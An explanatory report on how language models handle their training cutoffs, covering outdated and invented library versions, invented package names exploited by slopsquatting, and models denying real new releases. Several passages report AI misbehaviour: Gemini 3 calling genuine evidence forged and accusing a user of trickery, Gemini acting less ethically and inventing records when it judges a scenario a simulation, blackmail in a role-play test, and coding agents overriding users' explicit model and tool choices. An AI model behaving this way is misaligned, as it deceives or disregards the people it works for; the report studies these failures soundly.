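A developer can state the cutoff in the system prompt, as Anthropic does, so that the model doesn't have to guess it. This works only if the date is right. In the OpenAI developer forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and refused to "state reliably" any later facts. Another participant reproduced the behavior and noted that OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as August 31, 2025, fourteen months later. A third had obtained news up to June 2025 from the model without web search.

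A later thread, *Stealth Model Swap?*, reports the same date for GPT-5.5, whose documented cutoff is December 1, 2025. When a user asked it, without web search, for the latest OpenAI model it knew of, it named GPT-4o, from May 2024. Another user asked it for dated news of the war in Ukraine, and its account stopped in June 2024. A forum reply said OpenAI's internal team had been asked whether the cause was an outdated answer, the routing of requests to another model, or an error in the documentation. These are forum reports based on a handful of prompts, and a model's description of its own system prompt can be wrong.

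Researchers who want to test forecasting sometimes tell a model to behave as if its training had ended earlier, and the results make the forum users' suspicion plausible. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* that the instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases when they asked directly about a fact that had changed since the pretended cutoff, such as who the US president is. It worked in only about 19.2% of cases when the newer event merely influenced the answer. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, since it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 72.3% of cases, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 with the same prompt.

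If a developer mistakenly gives a model a cutoff that is a year too early, the model may well leave out a year of versions it knows about when a user asks about them directly, but that knowledge can still influence its other answers. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what they could have known before January 2023. The models still forecast outcomes from their training period much better than later ones. When they answered directly, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. A gap also remained when they reasoned in writing first, even though that reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the pretended cutoff. Similarly, when Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39%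 to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

A model can also read a cutoff in its prompt and then fail to apply it in its answer. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff they were told to pretend they had in one short sentence before answering. On indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the longer reasoning brought up facts it was supposed to ignore. Developers could try having an assistant restate its true cutoff in the same way, though Asai and colleagues tested only pretend cutoffs.

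### What a date in the prompt can repair

Suppose the assistant with the June 2026 cutoff receives two correct dates in its system prompt, the end of June for its cutoff and December 5, 2026 for today. It can work out that about five months have gone by, that the planned date for Python 3.15 has passed, and that several AI companies have probably released new models. Without those dates, it would have to rely on a year stated in its instruction data and a cutoff that may belong to an older chatbot.

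A model that knows the dates still doesn't know what happened in those five months, such as that Python 3.15 came out on October 9 instead of October 1, or that Claude Fable 5.2 exists. Its knowledge of the spring of 2026 is also still thin. It may keep writing about the summer of 2026 in the future tense, and some models even reject the date they are given.

If the prompt omits today's date or gives an old one, the assistant will underestimate how much it has missed. A stated cutoff that is too early can make it withhold versions it knows, but one that is too late is perhaps worse for questions about new releases. If the prompt put the assistant's cutoff at the end of November, the assistant could reasonably take its ignorance of Fable 5.2 as evidence that no such model exists. Developers can correct a wrong date in the prompt in minutes, but changing how a model uses the date takes further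 training.

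## The version numbers models write: old, invented and guessed

Even with both dates in its prompt, a model often has to write a version number it can't check. This happens most in the list of outside libraries that a program needs. Python's installer, pip, downloads libraries from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). If the list contains `numpy==1.24.3`, pip installs exactly that version of numpy, a library for numerical work. If it contains only `numpy`, pip picks the newest suitable version. An exact number, which somebody has to choose, stops a program from breaking when a library changes.

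Developers and models have often left out version numbers. *The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations* (2024) found version constraints in only 9% of more than 4,000 conversations, mostly because the user raised them. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow to see what they write when asked for versions. They named the collection PinTrace, after "pinning", the programmers' term for specifying an exact version.

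The questions date from 2020 to 2025 and cover 267 libraries. The researchers asked for every answer in two formats. In the inline format, the model writes a version in a comment beside each line that loads a library. In the other, it writes the code and a separate `requirements.txt` file that lists the libraries. Nine of the ten models gave more versions inline. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of library uses inline but only 6% in requirements files. The inline results therefore show what models write when the format makes it awkward to leave the version out. Where a model left it out, Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release as of February 2026.

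### Versions that nobody released

Of 26,691 inline library uses, 2,998 (11.23%) had a version that pip could not have found on PyPI. Wang and colleagues classified 2,757 of these, about 92%, as invented versions.

The 11.23% understates how often the models were wrong when they wrote a number, because the total includes blanks that the researchers filled with real releases. The study's rates imply that the models wrote about 20,000 inline versions, of which roughly 14% were invented. A few of these may be real releases that their developers later withdrew, since the study also counts withdrawn versions as invalid. The figures for individual models are less certain, because the paper's text puts the invalid share between 7% and 16%, but its main results table implies 9% to 21%.

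Several models wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, a version that doesn't exist. The Python package for OpenCV, an image-processing library, has four-part version numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. The models dropped the last part, leaving the three-part form that most libraries use. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each did so 16 times and Qwen3.5-397B 14 times. This error is unrelated to releases after the cutoff.

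In the other 241 cases, the package name was wrong. Python code often loads a library under a different name from the one on PyPI, and models wrote the wrong one, such as `scikit_learn` instead of `scikit-learn`. Some of these errors may come from the study itself, because its table for translating between the names is incomplete.

### Why the favorites are old

Most of the versions the models wrote exist, but they are old, and different models tend to choose the same ones. Across all ten models, 43% of the inline versions for numpy were 1.24.3, and 75% of those for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0. Version 1.24.3 of numpy came out on April 22, 2023 (NumPy, 2026), and at least nine more releases followed before April 2024, the earliest model cutoff the study lists.

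When a model continues `numpy==`, the most likely number is roughly the one that followed it most often in the training data. That number usually belongs to an older release because the data contains less text from just before the cutoff. Programmers also leave old version numbers in their projects, and others copy them into new projects, so examples of an old number can keep accumulating long after a newer version comes out.

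The same process can produce a number that appears nowhere in the training data. Version numbers in a series differ by small steps, so a model that has learned about 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 has also learned which digits are plausible in each position. Its guesses are more convincing when the series is more regular. If it begins with "2.2.", several digits could follow, and it has no list of releases to check the result against.

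Which error is more likely may depend on the request. If any version of numpy will do, the model can name the popular old one. If the user asks for an upgrade, the model has to name a newer version, which it has seen far less often. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the software company Sonatype in which 27.76% of 36,870 AI-assisted upgrade recommendations were hallucinated. That is well above the rates in PinTrace, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to prove anything.

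The researchers also measured how far each model's choices lagged behind its training cutoff. The median version was 9 months older than the cutoff for Kimi-K2.5 and 31 months older for Qwen3.5-397B, with the other models in between. But those two models chose versions of almost the same age, with median release dates in July and June 2023. Their lags differ because their listed cutoffs, which came from asking the models, are April 2024 for Kimi-K2.5 and January 2026 for Qwen3.5-397B. Kimi-K2.5's real lag is probably much longer than nine months, because it came out in January 2026 and models that misstate their cutoffs tend to give a date that is too early.

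Old versions also often fail to install. The code ran under Python 3.12, but numpy 1.24 supports Python only up to 3.11. Other old packages need the `distutils` module, which Python 3.12 removed. On a separate set of 724 tasks with automatic tests, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% with inline versions, mostly because installation failed before any test could run. The tenth, GPT-5.4, passed 49%.

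Wang and colleagues checked whether the version numbers were at fault by taking tasks where installation had failed and replacing the chosen versions with others up to three releases away, leaving the code unchanged. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model. A smaller number of programs installed correctly but called functions that the chosen version doesn't have.

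### Did six models guess numpy 2.2.5?

Eight of the ten models wrote some versions that came out after their listed cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were extrapolating, since "these strings cannot have been learned from training data". Their main example is numpy 2.2.5, which came out on April 19, 2025, and which six models wrote despite having earlier listed cutoffs. They don't name the six, but only six of the ten models have listed cutoffs before April 2025:

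| Model | Listed cutoff | Source of the cutoff | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | Asking the model | January 27, 2026 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | June 2024 | Asking the model | February 12, 2026 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | Developer | April 5, 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | Asking the model | July 21, 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | Asking the model | July 21, 2025 |
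| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Developer | February 19, 2026 |

Five of the six models came out after numpy 2.2.5, so it could have been in their training data if their listed cutoffs are too early. The listed cutoff could well be too early for the four models that supplied their own dates. Kimi-K2.5 has the earliest listed cutoff and wrote the most versions released after its listed cutoff, 95 in total. A listed cutoff that is too early would produce this result, but a model whose cutoff really is early would also have more later releases to guess.

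The study also lists the wrong cutoff date for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though that model isn't one of the six. It gives May 2025, but Anthropic's reliable cutoff for the model is August 2025 and the training cutoff is January 2026. The study may therefore count a library version from autumn 2025 as a guess even though Sonnet 4.6 had learned it.

Llama 4 Scout is a much better test. Meta released it two weeks before numpy 2.2.5 came out, so its training data can't have included that version, whatever its exact cutoff. The newest numpy release in August 2024 was 2.1.0. The rule for filling blanks can't explain the result either, because by February 2026 the newest release was in the 2.4 series.

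Scout could still have copied the number from a question. Forty of the PinTrace questions date from 2025, and programmers often include error messages when they ask for help. One common message, which NumPy's *Troubleshooting ImportError* reproduces, includes the installed numpy version. One user pasted it with "NumPy 2.2.6" in the forum thread *setting up pyradiomics in python3 virtual env't*. If a PinTrace question contains "2.2.5", all six models may have repeated it.

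Copying would also explain why the models agreed on 2.2.5, the fifth bug-fix release of its series. A model that knew numpy up to 2.1.0 could just as easily have guessed 2.1.1, 2.2.0 or 2.3.0. Still, 2.2.5 is a plausible guess, because NumPy normally starts a new series twice a year and several earlier ones reached a fifth bug-fix release, including 1.19.5, 1.21.5 and 1.23.5. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could test the copying explanation by searching the questions for 2.2.5. Without that check, the best evidence in PinTrace that a model correctly guessed an unseen release is one version number from one model.

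The evidence that models make up version numbers is much stronger, because the 2,757 invented versions don't depend on any model's training cutoff. But many of them, like OpenCV 4.8.0, may be garbled forms of old releases rather than attempts to name a successor.

### Known vulnerabilities

Old versions are a security problem because people have had time to find flaws in them. Public databases list each known flaw under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, with the versions it affects. When models wrote versions inline, the share of tasks with at least one known vulnerable library version ranged from 36.70% (Qwen3-30B) to 55.70% (Kimi-K2.5). Depending on the model, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. For example, version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library installs without warning despite having seven known vulnerabilities.

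Most of the flaws were public before the models' listed cutoffs. But to avoid them, a model would have to connect a version number in one document with a security notice in another, and the code people copy from seldom includes the notice.

These rates don't apply to Python code in general. Wang and colleagues chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a flaw in a library harms a program only if an attacker can reach it. The rule for filling blanks also inflates the results, because the study counts the filled-in versions as the models' own choices.

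The clearest sign of this is Django 6.0.1, a release of a framework for building websites. It is the most common vulnerable version in the study, appearing 400 times across all ten models. The filling rule probably accounts for nearly all of these, since 6.0.1 was the newest Django release at the start of February 2026, though Wang and colleagues treat them as evidence of a bias that the models share. Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, after most of the listed cutoffs, and the same study reports that GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of August 2025, never wrote a version from after its cutoff. That can be true only if at least some of the 400 come from the filling rule.

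The rule matters most for requirements files. GPT-5.4 wrote about 176 versions in that format, but the study attributes 427 vulnerable versions to it, so the rule must have supplied at least 250 of them. Leaving the version blank is often sensible for a model with a long deployment gap, because pip then looks up the current release when someone installs the program. However, the same file may install different versions a month later.

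The inline results are more reliable. Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) wrote a version for more than 90% of inline library uses, which left few missing versions to fill in. Even so, each of the four had a known vulnerability in 46% to 52% of its tasks.

### Asking for safe versions, or supplying them

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would help. In one condition, they added an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In another, they gave the model a specific version for each library, which they had looked up in the vulnerability database and PyPI's release records. For 91% of the libraries, this was the newest release with no known vulnerability. For the rest, where no such release existed, they chose the one with the fewest. These are the shares of tasks with at least one known vulnerability for half of the models:

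| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction never lowered the share by more than 2.2 percentage points, and the share rose by 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered each question only once, so the smaller changes may be chance. Supplying versions lowered the share for every model. Some vulnerabilities remained because some libraries had no safe release, and because models added libraries that weren't on the list and chose those versions themselves.

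The instruction did change which versions some models chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24% of the automatic tests with it, up from 7%, and Kimi-K2.5 passed 29%, up from 14%. Sonnet 4.6 passed 46% when it was given the versions to use. Perhaps the two models switched to newer versions that Python 3.12 could install but that also had known flaws. GPT-5.4 gained nothing on these tests, probably because most of the versions it chose could already be installed.

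So a model can follow a correct version number when given one, but asking it to be careful doesn't give it information it lacks. The test leaves out the harder part of the job, working out which versions are safe, because the researchers had already done it. A person or program has to do that again whenever a new release or vulnerability appears.

### Invented package names

Models also invent whole packages. In *We have a package for you!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov repeated the test on five newer models, using the same questions about Python and JavaScript. In the corrected results from November 2026, the rate ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek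 V3.2, the only open model of the five, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has gone, at least among leading models.

Invented names are easy to overcount. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with lists of packages from 2025, so a package that appeared after the lists but before the test looked invented. They also counted correct code as wrong when a library's name in Python differs from its name on PyPI, which also caused trouble in PinTrace. After Churilov checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate fell by about a fifth, and the number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104.

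Churilov also judged each name by whether the package existed when the model wrote it. Tests of version numbers need the same rule, since an invented version can be released later. A model that wrote numpy 2.4.3 in February 2026 would have named a release that didn't exist until March 9.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were tested in both studies. According to the main results table in PinTrace, about 14% of each model's inline library uses had an unusable version, while in the other study only 4.1% and 4.8% of the packages they named were invented. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that version numbers are harder to get right. A library keeps its name for years and nearly every document about it repeats that name, but each version number appears in only some of those documents and differs from neighboring versions by a digit.

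An invented name is a more dangerous error, however, because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and publish harmful code under it. A developer who trusts the model's suggestion would install that code. This attack is known as slopsquatting. Because all five models invent some of the same names, one registration could reach users of several companies' products.

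So far, such registrations seem rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The list of names common to all five models was accidentally public for those six months. Names on it were registered no more often than the rest, but the experiment could have detected only a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

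An outsider can't exploit an invented version of a real library in the same way, because only the library's maintainers can publish releases under its name. Installing the invented version normally fails, so the developer finds out at once. An old version with a known vulnerability installs normally, so the developer gets no such warning.

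## Treating real new releases as fiction

A model that writes numpy 1.24.3 in a new program overlooks later releases without denying that they exist. A model usually denies a real release after a person or document supplies a name or date it hasn't learned. In June 2025, for example, a programmer edited code to use Claude Sonnet 4's correct identifier, `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`, and BugBot, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, flagged the edit as a bug. According to its report, which the programmer quoted in a forum post titled *FALSE BUG*, the identifier was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist and the name broke Anthropic's naming conventions, and the program's calls would fail.

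BugBot was right that the pattern had changed, but it treated the change as proof of a mistake. The old identifier, `claude-3-5-sonnet-latest`, had the number before "sonnet", and Anthropic had since reversed the order. The new identifier ends in a date, May 14, 2025, which suggests a recent release.

### How the denial takes hold

A model can explain an unfamiliar version or date in several ways. The version may have come out after the training cutoff, the user may have made a typo, the document may be fiction, somebody may be trying to trick the model, or the conversation may be a test. A model that assumes the present is near its training cutoff has already ruled out the first explanation, so it chooses among the others and interprets later evidence to fit its choice.

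More evidence may not convince a model that time has passed if it started out thinking a trick was more likely. Suppose a model trained to the end of 2024 starts with a 5% chance that it is now late 2025, a 1% chance that it is still 2024 and the user is faking a later date, and a 94% chance that it is 2024 and the user is honest. The user then shows it a news article dated November 2025. The article rules out the third possibility and fits the other two equally well, so the probability of late 2025 rises to 83% (five parts in six). If the model had instead started with 1% for late 2025 and 10% for a trick, the same article would raise the probability of late 2025 to only 9%. Ten more articles would not raise it further, because a determined trickster could have faked those too.

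Language models don't work through such sums, but the example shows that a model's conclusion depends on whether it rates the passage of time as more likely than a trick. It should, since every conversation takes place after the model's training. Evidence the user couldn't have faked, such as a page the model fetches itself, can also show which explanation is right.

A model can even accept the evidence and still keep the wrong date. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user describes sharing a security camera picture with Google's model, which insisted that the year on it was wrong. The user eventually persuaded the model that the information came from 2025, but it concluded that the user was sending it from the future and that the present was still April 2024.

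### Gemini 3 and the current date

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model insisted that the year was 2024 and accused Karpathy of trickery. When he offered news reports, pictures and search results as proof, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the pictures. Karpathy then noticed he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, the model wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and confirmed the news he had shown it.

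Without search, Gemini 3 couldn't check the date, and it could reasonably have replied that it couldn't confirm what Karpathy said. Instead, it claimed to find signs of forgery in genuine images. It changed its answer only when it could fetch the evidence itself, which suggests it had assumed a trick. However, this was a single conversation, and the details come from Karpathy's account.

A model can still treat a real release as fiction when it has search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, examines Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and answers on four questions about current affairs. When asked which language models were at the frontier, Gemini described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its reasoning as "speculative LLM models", although OpenAI and xAI had already released them and both names were in the search results.

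When asked about the US vice president, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". It also took the current date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as evidence that somebody was testing it with an imaginary scenario. Developers supply the date to prevent this kind of confusion, but a model that already suspects a test can treat the date as part of it.

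The final answers were mostly reasonable. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War, although its reasoning had suggested that news reports about the department were satire or came from an alternate reality. The author mainly complained that the model spent so much time and text on imaginary scenarios. Four questions from one user are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that a model can answer correctly even after denying real events in its reasoning.

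### The date-disbelief study

On June 14, 2026, Josh Engels, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted a more systematic study, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the company's language model interpretability team. The researchers wrote 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document dated 2026. Another AI model then checked whether each response expressed doubt that the year was 2026, in either the reasoning or the answer. The score is the percentage of responses that did, so a model that never comments on the date gets a low score whatever year it assumes.

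To find out which part of training produces the doubt, the researchers looked at *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). In this stage, which follows the main training, developers train a model on example prompts paired with responses, often written by another model, the teacher. After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash doubted the date but Ai2's open model Olmo 3 didn't.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of responses: the originals, generated by two other open models, and one new set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses showed doubt about the date, while the copy trained on the original responses did not. Among the three newer teachers, those with higher scores produced copies with higher scores, but each copy scored somewhat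 lower than its teacher.

When the researchers mixed the original and Gemini responses at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then separated out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date, and varied what the model learned from them:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Original | Present |
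| Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present, almost unchanged |

The last row is surprising. If the model learned to doubt dates only from responses that mention them, removing those responses should have stopped it. The other Gemini responses are apparently enough to produce the doubt, unless the model also sees examples that treat dates normally. The researchers don't know why. Their filter may have missed milder doubts, or the model may infer from the general style of the responses that it should behave like Gemini in other ways too.

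Other models have this problem too. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post briefly tested two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, against Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. The Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader gave no figures and asked the team to publish its prompts, so the reader's prompts were probably different from the team's.

The study shows that the behavior continued in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out three months after Karpathy's exchange, but it doesn't cover Gemini 3.5 or Gemini 4. At least one later model still had the conditions for the behavior. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on May 19, 2026, so its deployment gap was already more than fifteen months at release.

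### Which explanations researchers have tested

These experiments establish that a model can learn date disbelief by imitating a teacher, but they don't explain how the teacher acquired it.

A model may treat a real release as fiction because its sense of the present is out of date. A model that assumes it is 2024 will find a document from 2026 strange, and it may have two conflicting senses of the year. But old pretraining data alone doesn't explain the disbelief. All the copies of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretrained weights, and so the same gap in knowledge, yet the copy trained on the original responses accepted the date. Fine-tuning may have changed the year the copies assumed, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that the years in instruction data largely determine the year a model states. We can't tell from the disbelief score whether that happened here.

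Another candidate is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. Many of the tasks are artificial, so a model might learn to expect artificial situations. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by the same team, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds behaved similarly on tests that included unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. In the later study, the team found traits including date disbelief in Gemini without reinforcement learning. So a model can show the disbelief without going through reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source if an earlier Gemini developed the disbelief that way and then wrote training responses for its successors.

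One reader of the February blog post wondered whether the habit was partly a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. A model trained to distrust such text might also distrust surprising news. This would fit Gemini's doubts about its own search results, but it is still a guess.

Finally, Gemini may tend to treat prompts as tests. Its reasoning in the February examples mentions tests repeatedly, but the date-disbelief study includes some indirect evidence against this explanation. The researchers separated out 2,327 prompts for which either response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Changing which teacher's responses the model learned from on those prompts affected date disbelief no more than the researchers expected. If the doubt came mainly from a habit of suspecting simulations,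 those responses should have had a larger effect. Doubt about the date may also cause the suspicion of a test, because a model that firmly assumes it is 2024 has to explain a page from 2026 somehow.

### Why it matters what a model takes to be real

A model that treats a request as fiction may make up facts in its answer. Doubt about the date does little harm if the model still answers as though the date were right. In the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add links supporting some claims about a war, and every link led to a missing page. Its explanation was that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website supplied several good sources when the user asked for them. The model's explanation may be wrong, since an agent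 that doesn't search can invent links whatever year it assumes.

Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* has stronger evidence from three sets of invented scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini manages a clinic's patient records and must make them 100% complete before an audit, but some of the data is missing. In another, it has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024. The hints are wrong 30% of the time, and Gemini can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. Another AI model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini had acted ethically and what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in.

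Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation. In one response, Gemini reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". These results show only an association. The label may change Gemini's behavior, or scenarios that make cheating more likely may also look more like puzzles.

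Gemini was also right that these scenarios were artificial, whereas a model that rejects a real 2026 document is wrong. The researchers warn that a model that readily treats scenarios as puzzles to solve may do the same in real use when a situation resembles a puzzle. A coding assistant that took `claude-fable-5-2` for a made-up name in an exercise might invent a price and settings for it, since accuracy wouldn't matter for an imaginary model.

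A model that doubts dates won't necessarily behave badly as well. The date-disbelief study also measured how often Gemini resorted to blackmail in a fictional company. Changing the teacher on 540 role-play prompts was enough to produce or remove the blackmail, but had no special effect on date disbelief. The two behaviors seem to come from largely different parts of the training data.

### When coding agents replace a correct name

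BugBot only flagged the new name, but an agent that can edit files can change it. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, a user reports that Google's own coding assistant kept replacing `gemini-2.5-flash` with `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-04-17`, an older preview. It also substituted that older name for a preview of Flash Lite, a separate model, so a project meant to use two models ended up with one. The assistant kept changing the names back unless the user specified the newer ones at the start of each session.

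The user blamed the assistant's built-in guidelines, which named only the April preview as the fast and efficient choice. If the user is right, the assistant was following outdated instructions rather than relying on old knowledge from training, and Google could fix the problem by editing the guidelines. The code would look the same either way.

Agents have overridden explicit instructions in other settings too. Microsoft (2026) tested whether an agent would use a new command-line program for starting SharePoint projects, which was due to replace an older generator. The agent wrote the old command from memory. When the testers told it to use the new program, it concluded that they were being imprecise and used the old generator anyway. Microsoft attributes this to years of tutorials and talks recommending the old generator and to how little text mentions the new program. This case involves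 a new tool rather than a new version, but the agent made the same mistake of treating a correct name as the user's error.

An agent can even reject the name of the model it runs on. In the forum thread *Model Discrepancy*, a Cursor user had selected Claude Sonnet 4, and the system prompt named that model. The agent replied that the prompt was wrong, identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and said "there is no Claude Sonnet 4 as far as I know". The user suspected that Cursor had supplied the older model, but the reply is weak evidence of that, because a model's training text contains much more information about its predecessors than about the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* acknowledges that the company's models "don't know about themselves when they're trained".

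These reports show that replacements happen, but not how often. Replacing a model that someone chose is also different from the more ordinary error of suggesting an outdated one. Google's documentation for developers warns that coding agents often suggest retired models such as `gemini-1.5`. If the user hasn't chosen a model, the suggestion is outdated advice, and the agent may not be assuming that newer models don't exist. An agent that changes `gemini-2.5-flash` in existing code overrides a choice somebody already made. If the older model it substitutes is still available, the program keeps running, and the programmer may notice the change only by comparing the edited file with the original.

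## Mixing up what belongs to which version

An agent that keeps the right version number can still write code for a different version. Wang and colleagues measured which versions models use when nobody names one. When the user does name one, the model has to recall what that version contains, and it may supply something from an earlier or later one.

The Python chart library Seaborn has a function for drawing violin plots, which show how data is spread out. Its `bw` setting controlled how smooth the plot looked until Seaborn 0.13.0 replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini still wrote `bw` when the request named version 0.13.0.

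### Why versions blur together

Developers train a model on many years of code and documentation at once, with a single set of weights for all of it. A code file seldom names the library version its author used, which is usually recorded in a separate file, if at all. So the training data may contain thousands of violin plots that use `bw`, with nothing nearby to show that the setting belongs to older versions.

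*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) gives this mixture of old and new code as the reason models keep suggesting functions that a library's developers have marked for removal. An earlier measurement, cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), put the share of such outdated calls at 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries.

### A test across 29 versions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on about 124,000 questions about the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy (for scientific computing) and PyTorch (for neural networks). It covers the 29 versions of these libraries that programmers use most, based on a search of about 70,000 public lists of required libraries. Many projects still use versions that are several years old, so programmers often need answers about older versions.

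For each version, the researchers recorded which functions exist and which parameters each one accepts. They counted a function as present only if it appeared in both the official documentation and the installed library. *Stable* functions are identical in all the tested versions of a library. *Evolving* functions are those that developers added, removed or changed between those versions, and they make up 33% to 71% of the total, depending on the library.

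The models answered three kinds of question, with reasoning switched off:

- **Calling a function.** The model fills in a missing function call in real code from a public project.
- **Identifying a function.** The model gives the name of a function from a description that leaves the name out.
- **Recalling parameters.** The model lists all the parameters of a function in a given version.

A program then classified each wrong answer by looking it up in the record. If a function exists in the requested version but isn't the right one, the answer is *invalid*. If it exists only in other versions, the answer is *anachronistic*, and if it exists in no version, the answer is *unknown*. Wrong parameters are either anachronistic or unknown.

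Models rarely gave a function name from the wrong version. Such answers never exceeded 3% for any model or library, and most errors were either real but wrong functions or made-up ones. Parameters were a different matter. These are the results for PyTorch functions whose parameters changed:

| Model | Right for the version | From another version | From no tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 12.2% | 26.3% |
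| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.3% | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Anachronistic errors account for about a third of GPT-5.1's wrong parameters and about half of GPT-5.5's, so invented parameters have fallen more than mix-ups in the newer model. Some parameters in the last column may be valid, because a function can accept inputs missing from its official list. Parameters from another version were also much rarer when models wrote an ordinary call instead of a full list, making up only 0.6% to 2.6% of the total, probably because the models left out less certain parameters.

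### One score for both kinds of function

The researchers combined the results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version, S is a model's score on stable functions and E is its score on evolving ones. The harmonic mean of the two is:

B = 2SE / (S + E)

A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number than an ordinary average. Scores of 100 and 50 give 67 instead of 75, so a model can't make up for poor knowledge of evolving functions with excellent knowledge of stable ones. SEUS is the average of B across versions, minus half the standard deviation of E across versions and half the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving functions.

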